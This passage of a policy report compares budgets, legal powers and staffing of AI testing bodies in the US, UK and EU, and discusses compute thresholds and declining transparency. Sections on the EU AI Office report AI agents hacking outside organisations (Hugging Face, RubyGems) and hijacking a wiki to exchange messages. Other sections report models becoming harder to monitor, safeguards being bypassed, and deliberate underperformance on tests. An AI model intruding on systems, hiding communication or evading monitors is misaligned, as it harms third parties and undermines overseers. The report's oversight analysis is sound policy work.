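The figure for leadership and support is what remains after subtracting the other rows. IFP's ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff would give a lower figure, $5 million to $9 million, so the split between rows is approximate.

More than three quarters of the money goes to staff. IFP budgets about $350,000 for each technical employee and, for simplicity, uses the same rate for everyone, which implies about 185 staff in the equipped version and 57 in the limited one. On the same assumptions, $15 million would support about 33 people and $10 million about 22. These figures suggest how the end of the loan could affect staffing, though they are not counts of the center's actual staff.

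The $350,000 is close to the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for developers' employees, but only $195,200 of it is salary. That salary is near the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplying it by 1.8 covers benefits, buildings and other costs of employment. IFP expects senior researchers to need more than the scale allows, which federal rules permit as an exception. Even so, the center mostly has to recruit people who accept a lower salary than developers pay because they want to do the work. Kratsios suggested "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government for a limited time.

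IFP seems too optimistic in expecting a good set of evaluations to last "many years" before it needs major changes, so that the people who build it can later move to other work. AISI's hacking tasks became too short to measure the best models within a few years. If tests keep going out of date that quickly, the $24.6 million for building them is a permanent expense.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on the center if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does to AISI. That figure is a poor guide to what the center needs, because both bodies test much the same models and the cost of a test does not depend on the size of the country running it.

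### Whether $5.7 million of computing is enough

IFP sets the compute budget as a percentage of staff costs. This is convenient, but the price of a test depends little on the number of employees.

A compute budget of $5.7 million would cover a year's AI use by nine or ten typical OpenAI researchers. The median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. The company's heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), so one of them would use up the $5.7 million in a working year. If the center spent the same percentage of its current $10 million on computing, it would have about $680,000, slightly more than the median researcher uses in a year.

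These amounts are also rising fast. Fortune (2026) reported that the median researcher was using a little over $600 a day in mid-August. At that rate, $5.7 million would have covered nearly forty people. If OpenAI measured both figures in the same way, the number of researchers this sum could cover fell by three quarters in about three months.

The comparison has two weaknesses. List prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI, which runs its own models. And OpenAI's researchers use AI agents to write code and run experiments all day, whereas the compute line is meant mainly for testing models. An evaluator could work with far less AI assistance, but it would then read transcripts and build tests more slowly than the companies it examines. If all 185 employees of the equipped center used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, the bill would be $111 million a year, more than the rest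 of the budget.

The cost of testing is a fairer measure of the compute budget. A suite of 100 long hacking tasks costs up to $250,000. At that price, the budget would pay for 22 suites, enough to run five on each of four systems a year. Testing as many systems as AISI does would take more than three times that budget.

But actual costs are probably several times lower, so the line may be just enough for ordinary testing. That would leave nothing to spare for the longest tasks, where a single suite could cost $5 million. Tripling the line would raise the total to about $95 million, which is close to Obernolte's figure, although he doesn't appear to have reached it this way.

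A second estimate gives a similar yearly budget but adds a large initial expense. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, puts running costs at $67 million to $155 million a year and set-up costs at $155 million to $275 million. The main difference is that this center would keep copies of the most advanced models on its own computers so that its staff could examine the weights. This would require a cluster of 128 to 512 chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 512 chips around the clock would cost about $9 million a year.

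Protecting the cluster is much harder. FAS wants a facility that could withstand theft attempts by the best-resourced foreign intelligence services, and it cites an assessment that neither existing data centres nor the developers' own laboratories are that secure. Training cost matters indirectly, because a model that took half a billion dollars to build is worth stealing. A public evaluator that holds the model's weights becomes another place to steal them from, so a developer can reasonably refuse to hand them over until the government has built a secure enough facility.

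### Two hours of Anthropic's computing

The center's $10 million appropriation is tiny compared with a developer's spending. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour.

| Yearly budget | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to spend it on computing |
|---|---|---|
| The center's appropriation | $10 million | 2 hours 14 minutes |
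| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million | 6 hours |
| AISI's usual budget | About $80 million | 18 hours |
| IFP's equipped center | $84 million | 19 hours |
| Obernolte's figure | $100 million | 22 hours |

This comparison shows that the center could not compete with Anthropic at building models, and that Anthropic could easily outbid it for almost any specialist. But the equipped center would cost only about 0.2% of what Anthropic alone spends on computing in a year at its third-quarter rate, so Congress could not leave it underfunded on the grounds that testing is unaffordable.

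Comparing the center's budget with Anthropic's spending does not show whether $10 million is too little, because most of the computing Anthropic buys goes to serving customers and to its own research, and an evaluator does neither. Anthropic would spend even ten times the center's budget in less than a day, but IFP estimates that this amount would let the center do everything on its list. Anthropic would spend AISI's budget in 18 hours, yet AISI's staff found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. A better case for more money starts from the 22 employees that $10 million would support and the number of models they have to test.

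The American government may also be able to do more than the ratio suggests. In June 2026 the president gave the main work on hacking tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, which all have much larger budgets than the center. Nobody outside the government knows how much of that money they spend on testing AI.

### What more money would not change

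The center has no power to compel anyone. Developers submit models under voluntary agreements, and Transformer notes that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to act on the center's findings. H.R. 9363 would mostly give a firmer legal basis to what the center already does. FAS asks the White House to study whether the center needs the power to demand evidence after an incident, as plane crash investigators can, or to require access to models for safety tests. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, which neither has introduced, would provide $100 million and put the center in charge of licensing private auditors.

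Even inside the government, the center had little influence on the largest decisions of 2026. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The center seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and the center's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results had little effect.

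Transformer adds that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the center. The difference could equally reflect worse testing by the center, its smaller staff, or limits on what it may disclose. AISI has no regulatory powers either. Its influence comes partly from its connections (its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI) and partly from its record of finding faults that developers want to know about.

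The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run the center. A larger budget would do little to attract the next candidate if the White House can dismiss a director within a week over a previous employer.

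In June 2026, administration officials told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it had reviewed while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. The center had published a critical evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro weeks earlier. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News found that they had not resumed. Two people told Transformer that the center is still testing models, so the halt limits only what the public learns.

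In October, three of the center's senior officials were due to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. Two former officials later told ABC News that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Because this arrangement is informal, no public order shows who may change or delay a finding.

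### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

The executive order behind the halt, signed on 2 June, set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models before release. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency run the classified process, and the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers (letter from Senator Budd's office, 2026).

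The framework could improve access a good deal. It is expected to allow up to 30 days of testing before release, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), while AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The center is supposed to play an important part. But outsiders cannot confirm the terms, because the White House has shown the framework only to companies that may take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those that reviewed it in August, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

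The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the result as "very partly" successful. In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group two months earlier, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

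There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Criminals can use a detailed report on what a model can do in a cyberattack to decide which model to choose and what to ask of it. Published test questions can end up in training data, which makes a high score much less meaningful. Some tests draw on classified knowledge, such as how nuclear weapons work. Developers will also share more about their models if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican who wants the center to publish again, accepts that the NSA should handle the most serious security questions and that foreign governments may try to steal or sabotage American models.

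There is also a case for White House control. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The episode with Anthropic's models supports this view, since the center's evaluations had little effect while its director was outside the inner circle. Some people who spoke to ABC News thought the move could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. Britain made a similar change in July when it moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Commerce may not be the ideal home anyway, because its main purpose is to promote economic growth. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State.

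These arguments justify less secrecy than the administration has imposed. They apply to methods of attack, test questions and some individual results, which the center could leave out of a public report or publish after the developer has fixed the fault. AISI publishes its findings on dangerous abilities in roughly this way. The security case for secrecy is even weaker for a Chinese open-weight model, because an attacker can download and test it without the center's help. Budd points out in the letter that the center's reports on DeepSeek warned American businesses about security flaws in models they might otherwise have used.

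Secrecy is hardest to defend for the framework's rules on which models it covers, how long the government may test them, what happens if a developer refuses, and who decides. An attacker gains little from knowing these rules, but companies outside the process need them to prepare. Axios reports that it was also unclear whether allied governments would be among the "trusted partners" with early access. Constantin (2026) argues in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that a classified benchmark combined with a 30-day preview makes a voluntary review mandatory in practice. If so, the government is regulating by rules that the public cannot read, and rivals and customers cannot tell whether it treats all developers alike.

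Political control is most dangerous when outsiders cannot see the results. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but such evidence is unlikely to emerge while the reports remain secret. An administration that dislikes a developer could just as easily exaggerate a finding against it. Britain's AISI also works close to the head of government, but it publishes its evaluations, so other researchers can check some of its conclusions. An American center with $84 million and no permission to publish would leave the White House better informed about frontier models, but everyone else would still have to take the word of the government or the developers.

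## The EU AI Office: strong legal powers and a small staff

AISI and the US center can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees. The European Commission can compel a developer to cooperate once the EU AI Act applies to its model. The Commission's AI Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator from that day. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 people. AISI has more money and staff than that unit, so the AI Office is the best available test of whether strong legal powers can make up for a smaller budget.

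### A legal duty triggered by training compute

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU from the most capable models, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026), includes biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

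It is hard to predict which models will be that capable, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips before a large run, so the duty can begin while the model is still in training.

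A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about fifty times the threshold. At the pretraining rate implied by DeepSeek's published figures, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8 million chip-hours, which would cost $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. The Colossus 2 data centre could do that much computing in less than six hours.

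### What counts, and who can check it

The Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. They count computing that contributes to a model's abilities, including pretraining, post-training and the generation of synthetic training data, but not computing used only to test the model. The total is larger than pretraining compute alone but much smaller than research compute, since most failed experiments presumably contribute nothing to the released model.

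Providers can estimate training compute by counting the operations or from the number of chips and their running time, the two methods that Epoch AI uses. Their estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Providers have far better information than outsiders because they know the number of parameters and tokens and can look up how long their chips ran.

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model also becomes a provider if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost around $20 million at DeepSeek's rate. Few companies that fine-tune an open-weight model come anywhere near that.

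The AI Office can ask for the records behind an estimate. If the operation count and the chip-hours give very different totals, at least one is probably wrong. To hide a large run, a provider would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. Because both come from the provider, a stronger check would compare them with the invoices of the cloud company that supplied the chips, or with the data centre's electricity use.

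It is unclear whether the Office has the staff to do this. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other organisations object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A precise check matters for models close to the threshold, where a provider has a reason to choose a low estimate. It hardly matters for the largest models, because an error of 30% cannot bring a model like Grok 4 below the threshold.

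### The powers since August 2026

Providers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission enforce them until a year later. Four articles of the Act contain the main powers, which Gao (高, 2026) summarises in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a provider | The answers are the provider's own account |
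| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and demand access to it, including source code | The documents must be insufficient, or the Commission must be investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model | An order to reduce a systemic risk requires serious concerns based on an evaluation |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |

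These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. This matters in an audit because a developer with something to hide might otherwise stay silent.

The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so it is small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. With 2025 revenue of about $4.5 billion, Anthropic could be fined at most about $135 million in 2026. It spent that much on computing every thirty hours in the third quarter of 2026. From January 2027 the limit will be at least $1 billion, because the company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Losing access to the European market would probably hurt a large developer more than either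 fine.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their stricter duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

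Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to the press but did not name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some leading developers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

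More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had ignored informal inquiries. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, though this process is slow.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases were the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, said the AI Office had found the documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests to the companies covered security, outside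 evaluation and monitoring. This closely matched the August requests, so some of them may be the same letters.

The Commission asked both companies for more details in November, including how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions for an auditor, and a developer must answer them. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine, but enforcement has lasted only three months and it may still do so.

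### What Brussels knew about the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI said its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from "a company blog post". Gao reports that Benifei called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

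Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, so the complaint is at least incomplete. Public accounts don't establish whether the report arrived before the blog post, so Benifei may still be right about the order of events. Even a prompt report would have left the Office dependent on OpenAI for the facts. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company that caused it.

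OpenAI's record on other incidents is worse. In May 2026 its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library. Independent security researchers made this public in September, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of attempted attacks.

Accounts conflict about a third case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that the Commission had received one but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay" and the incident happened in the spring.

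OpenAI may have broken the rules in these cases, or it may have read them narrowly. The Act does not clearly define how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Commentators also disagree over whether the Act covers such incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, concludes that this exemption leaves a gap, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. DIGITAL SME replies, in effect, that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may fall outside the duty. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reports that lawyers dispute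 the Act's reach.

This gap is more serious than the shortage of staff, because a larger office would have the same legal limits. It also weakens a main advantage of the compute threshold, which is that the Commission can learn about a large model while the developer is still training it. If the other duties begin only at release, the Commission may be unable to do much with that knowledge. Companies keep their most capable models in-house for months first, and the incidents of 2026 show that these models can do damage before release.

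### Thirty-six people and their helpers

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September report in The New York Times that the AI Office had about 40 people in its AI safety unit, presumably the same unit that had 36 in July. AISI has over 100 technical staff and no law to enforce, while the Office's unit also has to follow legal procedures that a court may later review. Replies from 30 companies about copyright alone would amount to nearly one per member of the unit, although other parts of the AI Office presumably handle many of them.

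In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help in evaluating risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That is roughly what the US center receives in one year. The money would buy about 40 runs of the expensive hacking suite described earlier if it were all spent on inference, but contractors also have to pay the people who design the tests.

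The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and its members can take part in evaluations. They are part-time advisers, so they can tell the Office what to look for but cannot do much of its daily work.

In August the Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on others' models and for whistleblowers, and it appointed a lead scientific adviser. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful of these relative to its cost, because an employee can reveal an incident that the Office would not have known to request information about.

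Critics consider this too little. The New York Times found that limited staff, limited money and fears about European competitiveness had held back enforcement, according to Uuk's October newsletter. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase the Office's staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects that with 36 people the Office will act mainly on complaints rather than check companies systematically.

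The Commission has replied mostly by pointing to its enforcement. Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps". She had earlier called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies, but neither statement promised more staff. Cooperation could save much work, since AISI already tests many of the same models, but AISI's agreements with developers may limit what it can share.

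### How many models will cross the line

The workload depends on how many models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above various levels of training compute. It first estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment in chips, the computing each dollar buys and the length of the run.

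They then used data from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how the compute of other models compares with that of the largest, and adjusted this pattern for the number of models expected near the frontier. They drew as many models from the resulting distribution as they expected developers to release, and counted those above each threshold. They did this for a median scenario, which continues past trends, and for two others meant as plausible extremes.

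| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The counts are cumulative and use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, so they are a lower limit on the number of models above the EU threshold. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

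On the median projection, the Office would have slightly less than one such model per member of the unit at the start of 2027. By 2030 it would have about one and a half per person, even with the 160 people that the think tanks want. The real burden would be lighter because developers withdraw old models from sale, but heavier because many more models will lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

The three scenarios capture only part of the projection's uncertainty. Using the pattern of compute from a single unusual year, such as 2010 or 2017, can change the counts by up to a factor of two. The data also include only publicly known, notable models. Epoch AI warns that it may miss three quarters or more of the models two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier, and the EU threshold is moving toward that range. Epoch AI also made the projection before OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less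 training compute than GPT-4.5. If other developers did the same, the number for 2027 may be closer to the conservative scenario.

Even so, the number of models above the threshold will almost certainly grow, since all three scenarios reach dozens or hundreds by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either grow or raise the threshold over time. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but raising it would reduce the number of models covered only temporarily. In the median scenario, models above 10²⁷ FLOP appear about a year after those above 10²⁶, and more than 100 models exceed 10²⁷ FLOP by 2030.

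### Whether training compute is a good trigger

Training compute has advantages for a regulator. A developer knows the figure, at least roughly, before training begins. Calculating it costs almost nothing, and it is harder to manipulate than a test score, which a developer can lower by making the model perform badly on purpose. Epoch AI also finds it a useful proxy for a model's ability. The threshold exempts most small companies because they cannot spend $16 million on a single model.

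The threshold gets out of date in two opposite ways. As chips improve, more developers can afford to cross it. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing as it did the year before, as Epoch AI expects, the cost of crossing the threshold will fall from $16 million to less than $6 million in four years. The Commission will then have to deal with many models that are far behind the frontier and probably no more dangerous than older ones.

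At the same time, developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability. Even at the slowest rate Epoch AI cites, a factor of 1.8 a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two years later with less than a third of the compute. A model as capable as one the law would once have treated as a systemic risk could therefore stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of weak models it covers, but it would also exempt more of the capable ones.

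DeepSeek-V3 rivalled leading American models, yet its pretraining used only about a third of the computation at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. On that figure, the presumption would not apply to it. The Commission could still designate it, but someone would first have to test the model to show that it was capable enough, and the threshold was meant to make such testing unnecessary.

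Synthetic data causes another problem. Suppose a large model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training data for a smaller one. Generating that data takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the threshold. The guidelines count that compute, but if they do not also count the compute used to train the large model, the smaller one can gain much of the large model's ability while staying well below the threshold.

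Training compute also doesn't reflect the token budget people give a model, which made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests. In practice, raising one model's token budget may therefore change its performance more than switching to a model on the other side of the threshold would.

Despite these weaknesses, the threshold works reasonably well for deciding which developers have to report and answer questions first, and no alternative is as cheap. The weaknesses would be serious if the Commission treated the threshold as a measure of danger. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but somebody has to run them, and they go out of date. The threshold is probably best used as a first filter, combined with cheap tests of smaller models that perform unusually well. The Act already allows this, but the Office needs enough staff to run the tests and defend its decisions.

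### Whether legal power can replace money

The power to compel cooperation helps most with the access problems that limit AISI, because a provider that refuses a valid demand from the AI Office risks a fine. The Office can also make companies do part of its work. A few officials can write good questions in a few days, and the developer then has to search its logs and explain its tests. For checking records and claims, a small office with strong powers may therefore achieve more than a well-funded one without them.

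Legal powers make up for a small staff less well in evaluations. Article 92 can give the Office access to a model, but the Office still needs people who can design a biology test or notice that a model is cheating. Even if it hires contractors, it needs specialists of its own to choose them and judge their work. A developer that doubts the Office's ability to run a serious evaluation also has less reason to answer its questions fully.

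The power to demand documents is also limited because the Office must know what to ask for. It could question OpenAI about RubyGems only after outside researchers had discovered the incident. Random inspections would help, but they take far more staff than reacting to news reports.

Most of these gaps are fairly cheap to close. At the $350,000 per person that IFP assumed for the US center, the 124 additional people the think tanks want would cost about $43 million a year, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The EU would probably pay less, since its salaries are lower than those of American specialists. Hiring them would not extend the Act to models still inside a company, though, or settle whether the Commission is willing to use its strongest powers. According to the New York Times, von der Leyen and her commissioners had still not decided in September whether to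 regulate AI more strictly, because they feared economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

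## What developers withhold and what outsiders can still measure

The AI Office has to demand documents about training because developers seldom publish them any more. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the number of parameters and training tokens, from which anyone can calculate the training compute. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

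OpenAI also wrote that it planned to give more technical details to outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. So in 2023 it already treated publishing details and showing them to an auditor as separate decisions.

Most other leading developers now do much the same. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, although anyone could download the weights. Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. DeepSeek is an exception because it published its chip-hours.

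### A falling score for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores each developer out of 100 on what it discloses about building a model, the model itself and its use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and what effects this has.

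Part of the fall may come from changes in the survey. The 2025 edition added indicators on data collection, usage and monitoring, and covered several companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. Both changes make it harder to tell how much companies' behaviour changed, though the Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 cases suggest that some did become more secretive.

The scores also vary with the type of customer. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine on the indicators about how a model is built, which include data and compute. Business customers presumably ask about these details before they buy. If so, secrecy about training is partly a commercial choice, and companies can disclose more when they have a reason to.

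In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They collected 186 reports developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored each for what it reported on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content. They also interviewed developers.

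Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could report authoritatively on where their data came from, their costs and their infrastructure. Developers said in interviews that these disclosures were a low priority unless they helped sell the product or the law required them.

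The comparison is a little unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues accepted blog posts and press releases from developers but only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards from most outsiders, which would make the outsiders look more rigorous. They also left out reports by AISI and similar bodies on subjects outside the study's scope, such as biological weapons. The split between subjects is more convincing because it follows from what each kind of evaluation needs. Outsiders can measure bias by querying a model, but they can't learn from its answers what the developer paid its data workers.

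### What each kind of secrecy prevents

Outsiders can estimate the cost of a training run much more precisely when the developer publishes the chip-hours used. DeepSeek did so for DeepSeek-V3, so only the price per chip-hour is uncertain. At $1.50 to $3, the run cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI also had to guess the number of chips and the length of the run, so the top of its range is nine times the bottom, compared with twice for DeepSeek-V3.

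An error of that size has little effect on a safety test, which doesn't depend on what the model cost. It matters more for laws that set a threshold for training compute, because journalists and researchers cannot check whether a developer near the threshold has declared the right figure.

Secrecy about training data makes test scores harder to interpret, because a model that saw a benchmark's questions and answers during training can score well from memory. An auditor with the data could search it for the questions, although a simple search would miss translations and paraphrases. Without the data, testers can compare the model's score on old questions with its score on new ones of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions suggests memorisation, but a similar score does not rule it out.

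The usual remedy is to write new questions and keep them secret. This takes experts' time, so secrecy about training data makes a good test more expensive to run. When a tester runs a closed model, the questions also pass through computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the tester has to trust the developer not to train on them.

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and these steps can show an evaluator why a model did something. Developers often give customers only a summary of the steps, which may leave out what an evaluator is looking for, such as a statement that the model might be taking a test. In its study of sabotage, AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5.

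Even full access to a model's written reasoning now reveals less than it did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports what AISI found, while testing models before release, about how easily an overseer could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The overseer usually relies on a second model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A related AISI post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

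A developer can cause this loss without meaning to. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its Astra model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said it had not intended this. A disclosure law can make a company hand over stored reasoning, but it cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote down, though it can at least require a warning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

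Outsiders also cannot test models that a company uses only internally, so public measurements lag behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an example from Anthropic's benchmark scores. Including unreleased models raises the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9. It also makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, a reading that the released models alone could support. Outsiders have the extra data only because Anthropic let an evaluator look at them.

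### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

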